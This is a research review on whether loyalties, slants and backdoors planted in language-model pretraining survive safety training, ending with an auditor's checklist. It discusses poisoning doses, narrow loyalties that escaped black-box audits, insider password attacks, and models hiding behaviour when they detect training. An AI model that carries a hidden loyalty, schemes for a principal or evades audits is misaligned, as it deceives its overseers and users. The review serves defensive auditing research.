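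The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers asked every question in eight forms, with both orders of the options. Of the questions, 2,671 came from the same scenarios as the planted documents, and the other 1,503 had no matching documents.

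All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's recipe, but no reinforcement learning. SFT used about 2.15 million conversations, including some 150,000 safety examples, and DPO used about 270,000 pairs. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the questions with matching documents. The prompts identified the base models as an AI and the chat models as an AI assistant.

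| Change to the pretraining text | Base model | Chat model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 44.7% | 41.0% | – |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 70% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 81% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 54% |
| Aligned documents in an extra final stage | 0.9% | 14.4% | 61% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | Effect reversed |
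| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 26% |
| Misaligned documents in an extra final stage | 73.5% | 47.5% | 23% |

Much of the effect of the aligned documents survived post-training. It extended to questions without matching documents, where the model that had seen aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action 9.6% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the clean model. The planted documents had also changed some of the base models' answers to a personality questionnaire about traits such as manipulativeness, but post-training removed most of those differences.

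The figures in the last column depend too much on the prompt to show that post-training keeps what agrees with it and removes most of what doesn't. When the prompt didn't describe the assistant, the model with aligned documents in midtraining kept only 28% of the effect, and the one with misaligned documents kept 43%.

The strangest result is that, after post-training, the model that saw misaligned documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action much less often than the clean model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help a model represent it more clearly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. But this model's rate of misaligned choices had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on misaligned documents, and the researchers can't explain why. They also trained only one model of each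 kind, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the pattern. If the result holds up, a planted disposition can end up reversed after post-training, and nobody could infer from the chat model's answers what the pretraining text contained.

### Does the pretrained behaviour come back?

Tice and colleagues then trained the finished chat models on another 729 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming tasks. Whatever their pretraining mix, the models generally stayed close to the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training, rather than drifting back towards their pretrained behaviour as the elasticity argument predicts.

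The part of the planted effect that survived post-training also persisted through the further training, so it was not fragile. The part that post-training had removed did not rebound, which counts in favour of override. The model with misaligned documents throughout is the most informative case, because its rate had fallen by 24 points in post-training and a return would have been easy to see. In the clean model, a full return to the base rate would have been a change of less than four points, which is harder to see.

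The result is weaker evidence against rebound than it first appears, because the further training used material similar to what had made the model a chat model. The multiple-choice questions came from midtraining, and the researchers had already repeated them during SFT. The Python tasks came from Olmo 3's post-training data. More training of this kind is a gentle test, and it may have reinforced the assistant's habits. Bach and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on ordinary instructions weakened safety behaviour.

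The effect was very different when the researchers fine-tuned their four main models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned, and the aligned documents gave no protection. No pretraining mix did consistently better than the others, so there is also little sign that the misaligned documents had left a hidden disposition that this training could bring back. But the researchers compared the models only after this training, and measuring how quickly each one changed would have been a more sensitive test.

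### The experiments compared

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Stage | Post-training that followed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Backdoor with a trigger | Fine-tuning after pretraining | Safety training on clean data | The backdoor |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish or repeated prompts after a trigger | Throughout pretraining | SFT and DPO | Both behaviours |
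| Zhang and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger | Throughout pretraining | SFT and DPO, including safety data | No measurable loss of safety, but disrupted replies |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preferences between products and false factual claims | Throughout pretraining | SFT and DPO | A consistent bias towards the planted side |
| Graf and colleagues | Preferences between companies | Throughout pretraining | SFT | 40% of the effect in the smallest model, 4% to 14% in the two largest |
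| Tice and colleagues | Aligned behaviour by AI systems | Throughout pretraining, or late | SFT and DPO | 28% to 81% of the effect, depending on the stage and the prompt |
| Tice and colleagues | Misaligned behaviour by AI systems | Late in pretraining | SFT and DPO | 23% to 43% of the effect, depending on the stage and the prompt |
| Tice and colleagues | Misaligned behaviour by AI systems | Throughout pretraining | SFT and DPO | Effect reversed |

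The results of the two experiments on preferences could describe the same process, even though one reports persistence and the other reports that most of the effect disappeared. A bias that has shrunk by 80% still counts as persistent under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

None of these experiments planted a political stance and then applied post-training that argued for the other side or taught the model to stay neutral on that subject. The experiments with harmful requests and misaligned documents come closest, but even they are only loosely comparable, because Tice and colleagues' safety data mostly cover toxic content and dangerous requests, while their test covers deception and power-seeking.

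### Larger models and stronger post-training

The evidence on model size is mixed. The planted preference faded more in Graf and colleagues' larger models, but their largest had only 1.3 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat their prompts after the trigger, but saw no clear pattern for the other behaviours. Ji and colleagues' work on elasticity suggests that pretraining would have a stronger hold on larger models.

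Planting a behaviour doesn't seem to be harder in larger models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. That finding is about how much text it takes to plant a behaviour, which might still be easier to remove from a large model.

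All these models are far smaller than current commercial models and had much less training. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 5% of a full OLMo pretraining run. A more capable model might learn a planted stance as a general view rather than as a set of sentences, which could make the stance either more durable or easier to find and correct in post-training.

Post-training in these experiments was also lighter than in commercial practice. Zhang and colleagues stopped at DPO, as did Tice and colleagues, and Graf and colleagues stopped at SFT. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether the effects of midtraining hold up under different kinds of post-training, and cites one case in which they lasted through reinforcement learning.

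In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers taught a base model during midtraining that unsafe behaviour belongs to a context marked by an invented word. They then post-trained the model on unsafe data within that context and tested it without the word. The association made the model less misaligned outside the marked context, after SFT and after reinforcement learning. But the effect depended on the training settings, and cues that resembled the marked context could bring the unsafe behaviour back.

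A planted effect that seems to have gone after SFT may still matter later. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were ordinary web text for one and safety data for the other. After identical SFT, the two were closely matched in refusal of harmful requests, instruction following and capability. But their refusal rates diverged when both were then given the same DPO, and the same happened with a reinforcement learning algorithm. The pretraining text had left a difference that the usual checks after SFT didn't detect. The same could be true of Graf and colleagues' larger models, which showed near-zero effects but were never trained beyond SFT.

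## Judging whether safety training would erase an implanted loyalty

None of the planting experiments tested a hidden loyalty, so predicting whether safety training would erase one means arguing by analogy with political slant. That analogy fits some kinds of loyalty better than others.

### Three kinds of loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a "secret loyalty" as one that nobody has disclosed to the people who run, audit or use the model. The principal it serves could be a government, a company or a single executive. The activation condition is the circumstance in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. It can be a password, a subject, a kind of user, or the model's own judgement that it has a good opportunity.

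*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts loyalties by how wide their activation conditions are and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. Suppose a model is loyal to a shipping company. A model with a general favourable attitude would praise the company whenever it came up. A model with a narrow conditional loyalty would compare shipping companies fairly for everyone except the officials of one port authority, whom it would steer towards the company. A model that plans on the company's behalf would work out for itself what the company wants, look for chances to help it in any task, and hold back when somebody might notice.

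Planning requires much more of a model than the other two do. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker specifies only a goal, and the model has to identify who the principal is, what the principal wants and which actions would help, and judge whether the risk of detection is acceptable.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use a similar scale, which runs from systematic ideological bias through triggered backdoors to loyalties that a model pursues by scheming. They consider bias the least worrying because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking a model about political subjects. This works for bias that shows in ordinary answers, but they also note that RLHF can suppress overt bias while subtle patterns often persist. Repeated questions could miss those patterns.

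A political slant is most like the general favourable attitude, because both appear across many conversations. The planted preferences between companies were also attitudes of this kind.

### The argument from slant to loyalty

A pessimist might argue as follows:

1. Pretraining text can give a model a loyalty, just as it can give it a slant.
2. Post-training leaves a pretrained slant in place and only stops it from showing.
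3. Safety training would affect a loyalty in the same way.
4. So a planted loyalty would survive safety training.

An optimist could replace the second premise with the claim that post-training removes a slant and conclude that safety training would erase the loyalty. Both versions of the argument also depend on the other two premises.

The planting experiments gave mixed results on how much survives post-training. Even if researchers settled this for political slants, they would still need to show that safety training affects an implanted loyalty in the same way.

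The survival of a political slant through ordinary post-training is weak evidence that an implanted loyalty would survive training aimed at it. A slant often survives because nobody trained against it, as with the standard preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used. A developer who saw a model secretly favouring a shipping company would train against that behaviour directly, and would probably look for the cause as well.

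But a developer can deliberately train against only the behaviour that someone has noticed. Post-training might weaken an undetected loyalty even less than it weakens a slant, because few of the training examples would relate to it. The comparison with slant can therefore make post-training look either more or less effective against a loyalty than it would be, depending on whether the loyalty shows during training.

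### Could pretraining text create a precise loyalty?

A model picks up a political slant from the many political documents already in its corpus, but an attacker who wants to plant a loyalty has to supply much of the text, and can't be sure that it will get past the developer's filters or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call such attacks "spray and pray". They think it is unclear whether pretraining data can instil a sophisticated loyalty at all, because that may require precise changes in behaviour that are hard to make so indirectly. In the much simpler real case they cite, text that a security researcher placed in public code repositories later helped users get round the safety rules of DeepSeek R1.

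One fine-tuning experiment suggests that a conditional loyalty is hard to implant. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained chat models to encourage harmful actions that favour one politician, but only in a certain kind of conversation. After about 60,000 training conversations, the models showed the loyalty in only about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition. A simple backdoor with a fixed reply worked every time after fewer than 900 examples.

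The amount of poisoned data required may not by itself stop an attacker. Earlier research found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in pretraining. If a narrow loyalty needed 67 times as many, roughly the ratio in the fine-tuning experiment, an attacker would need about 17,000 documents. At 1,150 tokens each, the average Banerjee and Aarne use, these would total 19 million tokens, or 0.0003% of Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus. This is only an illustration, because the ratio could be quite different in pretraining.

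Keeping the loyalty specific to one politician looks like the harder problem. Lamerton and Roger's main models almost never showed the loyalty towards other politicians. When the researchers left out the examples of when not to act, the loyalty appeared in 19% of the conversations about other politicians, though they think the true figure may be nearer 13%. Most of these cases involved politicians similar to the principal. Web pages are a clumsier way than fine-tuning to teach a model such limits. Without those limits, a planted loyalty might appear as a general sympathy for one political camp, which evaluators would be much more likely to notice.

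*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who wants a model to favour Kim Jong Un but ends up with one that supports authoritarian governments in general. It finds little evidence so far that this kind of overgeneralisation will be a serious obstacle for attackers. However, it relies on two experiments, Lamerton and Roger's and Phantom Transfer, that both used fine-tuning, so they don't resolve the doubt about pretraining.

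Phantom Transfer makes disguised data harder to dismiss. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs*, the researchers made models favourable to the United Kingdom by training them on text after filtering out every obvious reference to the country. But naming the UK as a favourite country is very different from secretly planning on its behalf. On present evidence, an attacker who can tamper only with the pretraining data is more likely to produce a favourable attitude or a simple trigger than a narrow loyalty or a model that plans.

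If an attacker did plant a narrow loyalty, it might well last longer than a slant. A slant affects answers on common subjects, so post-training has many chances to change it. A narrow loyalty leaves nearly all answers unchanged, and those answers give post-training nothing to correct. A model that can plan could also behave well whenever its input suggests that it is being trained. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time could not yet scheme for an attacker but might be able to in the near future.

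*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, however, argues that a loyalty is most likely to last if the attacker adds it at the end of training, when no later training can wear it away. A loyalty in the main pretraining corpus has to last through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training.

### What safety training would never meet

Suppose that a developer post-trains a model on 100,000 prompts, chosen at random from the kinds of request that users make, and that the activation condition occurs in one request in a million. The probability that none of the prompts meets the condition is

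(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.90

So there is a 90% chance that post-training will include no example that bears directly on the loyalty. By contrast, a topic that makes up 2.5% of the prompts, about the share of Olmo's post-training documents that took a political side, would appear about 2,500 times.

A larger dataset may not help much. Tice and colleagues used about 2.15 million conversations for SFT. In a random set of that size, the chance of including at least one example that meets the condition rises to 88%, but the expected number is only about two, and two ordinary answers among two million are unlikely to change much by themselves.

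The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can learn from random tests. If the model gives a disloyal answer at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in N tests is (1 − p)^N. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

After 100,000 tests without a disloyal answer, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3 in 100,000. That limit is 30 times the rate at which the condition occurs in the example. If the model handles ten million requests a day, it could still give up to 300 disloyal answers daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests, all without a disloyal answer.

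Even this limit holds only if the auditor recognizes every disloyal answer. If the auditor notices only half of them, the limit doubles. The tests must also resemble future use, which an attacker can prevent. In one attack described in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), an insider waits until the model is in use and then puts a password into its standing instructions or the code it works on. The password could then be present in every conversation, even though it never appeared during testing.

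#### How training could reach a condition it never included

The sampling example leaves out that training on one prompt can change the model's responses to others, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. A model that learns to compare products fairly in thousands of conversations may therefore also do so for the port officials. Safety training could then weaken a loyalty even if no training prompt met its activation condition.

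Experiments with simple triggers show that this kind of transfer can happen. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to eight backdoors, each with its own three-word trigger. They planted most of the backdoors by continuing the models' pretraining, but one family of models had acquired its language-switching triggers during its original pretraining. The researchers then trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the others still worked.

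In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the trigger that switched the text to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, but removing a trigger for the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost unchanged. When the researchers trained the model on ordinary text without any triggers, all the backdoors kept working. This last experiment is closer to safety training that never includes the activation condition, and its result supports the pessimistic reading of the sampling example. But the training was short, about 84 million tokens, and continued the model's pretraining rather than teaching it to be a loyal or honest assistant.

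Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a deliberate version of this defence on models that use software tools. They planted one backdoor by fine-tuning, added a second whose trigger the defender knew, and then trained the second one out. Adding the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of the experiments. After the second was trained out, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. But the researchers still found traces of the original trigger in one model's intermediate layers, so good behaviour after this treatment doesn't prove that the backdoor is completely gone.

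In January 2026, Forethought listed as an open question whether a defender could train out a password-triggered loyalty without knowing the password. These experiments suggest that a defender often can remove simple backdoors this way, but it is less clear whether the same is true of a loyalty. Bouger and colleagues found that removal spreads from one backdoor to another when the two require similar changes inside the model, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) relies on the same similarity between backdoors that serve the same task. A defender who doesn't know what the loyalty does can't be sure of choosing a similar enough substitute. Ordinary safety training doesn't include this procedure, so the results support adding it but don't show that existing training would remove a loyalty.

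Training can also make a model more selective about when it shows an implanted behaviour. Huang, Puri and colleagues report that in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, training against the bad behaviour may have taught models to recognize their triggers better instead of removing it. Lamerton and Roger's models likewise became more selective when their training data included similar conversations in which the model behaved normally. But those models were also still being trained on examples of the loyalty. Safety training would include only examples of good behaviour, so the loyalty might fade.

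### A narrow loyalty that audits missed

Lamerton and Roger also used black-box audits to test whether auditors could find the loyalty by talking to the model, without access to its weights. They gave the auditors different amounts of information, from only the fact that a model can have a hidden objective to the identity of the principal and the condition that activates the loyalty.

Auditors who didn't know the principal never exposed the loyalty with any of five standard techniques, even when they knew the activation condition. These techniques included asking direct questions, supplying the start of an answer, and dropping the chat format so that the model continued text like a base model. Once the auditors knew the principal, the highest success rate for any technique was 17%. Petri, an automated auditing program, couldn't reliably distinguish the trained models from the originals unless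 it knew both the principal and the activation condition.

Each zero comes from only 30 replies, so by the formula above the true rate for a given technique and model could be as high as about 10%. The loyalty was also hard to bring out in conversations unlike those in its training. When Petri had full information, the three main models showed it in 40% to 50% of conversations. Models that learned it from more diluted data showed it in only 3 of 300 audits across all levels of information. Some of the failures may therefore have occurred because the loyalty seldom took effect, rather than because it was well concealed. An attacker with more resources might produce a loyalty that took effect more often, which would make it more dangerous but perhaps easier to find.

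The researchers added this loyalty by fine-tuning finished chat models and applied no safety training afterwards. Their result is good evidence that black-box tests can miss a narrow loyalty, but it provides no evidence that an attacker could plant one in pretraining or that it would survive the training that follows.

Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had a language model read 100 random examples from each dataset and rate how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples rated most concerning were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of three was. Random checks like these would be nearly useless on a pretraining corpus in which only one document in 100,000 is poisoned, because an inspector would have to read about 300,000 documents for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Searching for text about particular principals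 is more practical, and Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar approach for particular kinds of bad behaviour.

### A checklist for an auditor

The tests for political slant carry over to loyalty if the auditor replaces the two political sides with a suspected principal and several comparable actors. For the shipping company, these would be rivals of similar size and reputation. A model may speak well of a company because the company deserves it, so the comparison matters more than the tone of any one answer. When Petri had full information, even an untouched version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations.

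The steps are in order because the early ones determine what the later ones should look for.

| Step | Access needed | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that the model under test is the one that users get | A digital fingerprint of the weights in both places | The later results apply to the model in use |
| 2. List the likely principals, comparable actors and plausible activation conditions | None | Nothing yet, but later results cover only what is on the list |
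| 3. Search the data from every training stage for text that favours a listed principal | All the training data and records of where it came from | No obvious attempt to plant a loyalty to those principals |
| 4. Ask the base and chat models about each principal and the comparable actors | Both versions, preferably with their token probabilities | No general favourable attitude large enough for the questions to detect |
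| 5. Repeat the questions in other languages, in different roles and under the listed conditions | Ordinary use of the chat model | Disloyal answers are rarer than about 3/N in the situations sampled |
| 6. Compare the model's activations for each principal and the comparable actors | The weights | No trace of a kind that the method can find in similar models with a known loyalty |
| 7. Train copies of the model further, on neutral material and by adding and removing known triggers, then repeat step 5 | The weights and enough computing power to train them | The further training tried did not bring out a loyalty |
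| 8. Plant a known loyalty in a test model's pretraining and apply the developer's own post-training | The developer's whole training process | This post-training can suppress a loyalty of that kind, at that dose and model size |

The list of principals can be fairly short. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and another 500 to 2,000 counting every insider with access to the training systems. Activation conditions are much harder to list. With 25 principals, 40 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, step 5 takes 20,000 conversations, not counting comparisons with other actors. Even if all 20 conversations for a pair are clean, the model could still act on a loyalty up to about 15% of the time in that pair, so it makes sense to run more conversations on pairs that look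 suspicious from the data search or the base model.

The method in step 6 needs its own test. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the ability of such methods to read a planted behaviour depends strongly on how researchers trained the test model. A probe that finds a loyalty added by brief fine-tuning may miss one learned in pretraining. The planted model from step 8 would be the best to practise on, so an auditor with enough access should build it early and try every other step on it without telling the testers which model is which.

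An outside auditor will often have only ordinary access to the chat model, which is enough for step 5 and the chat half of step 4. With that access, the auditor can look for a general favourable attitude but can't rule out a narrow loyalty. Forethought suspects that leading companies do little more than audit their finished models. It expects that even audits combined with protection against swapped models won't be enough in the long run without tamper-proof records of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend also monitoring models in use, because no audit can give complete certainty.

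If none of the eight steps finds evidence of a hidden loyalty, the auditor should limit the claim to what the tests covered. The report could say that the auditor tested 25 named principals under 40 conditions, would probably have noticed a loyalty that acted in more than 15% of conversations for any combination of principal and condition, and confirmed that the developer's post-training suppressed a similar loyalty in a test model. It should not say that the model has no hidden loyalty, since an untested password could still activate one.
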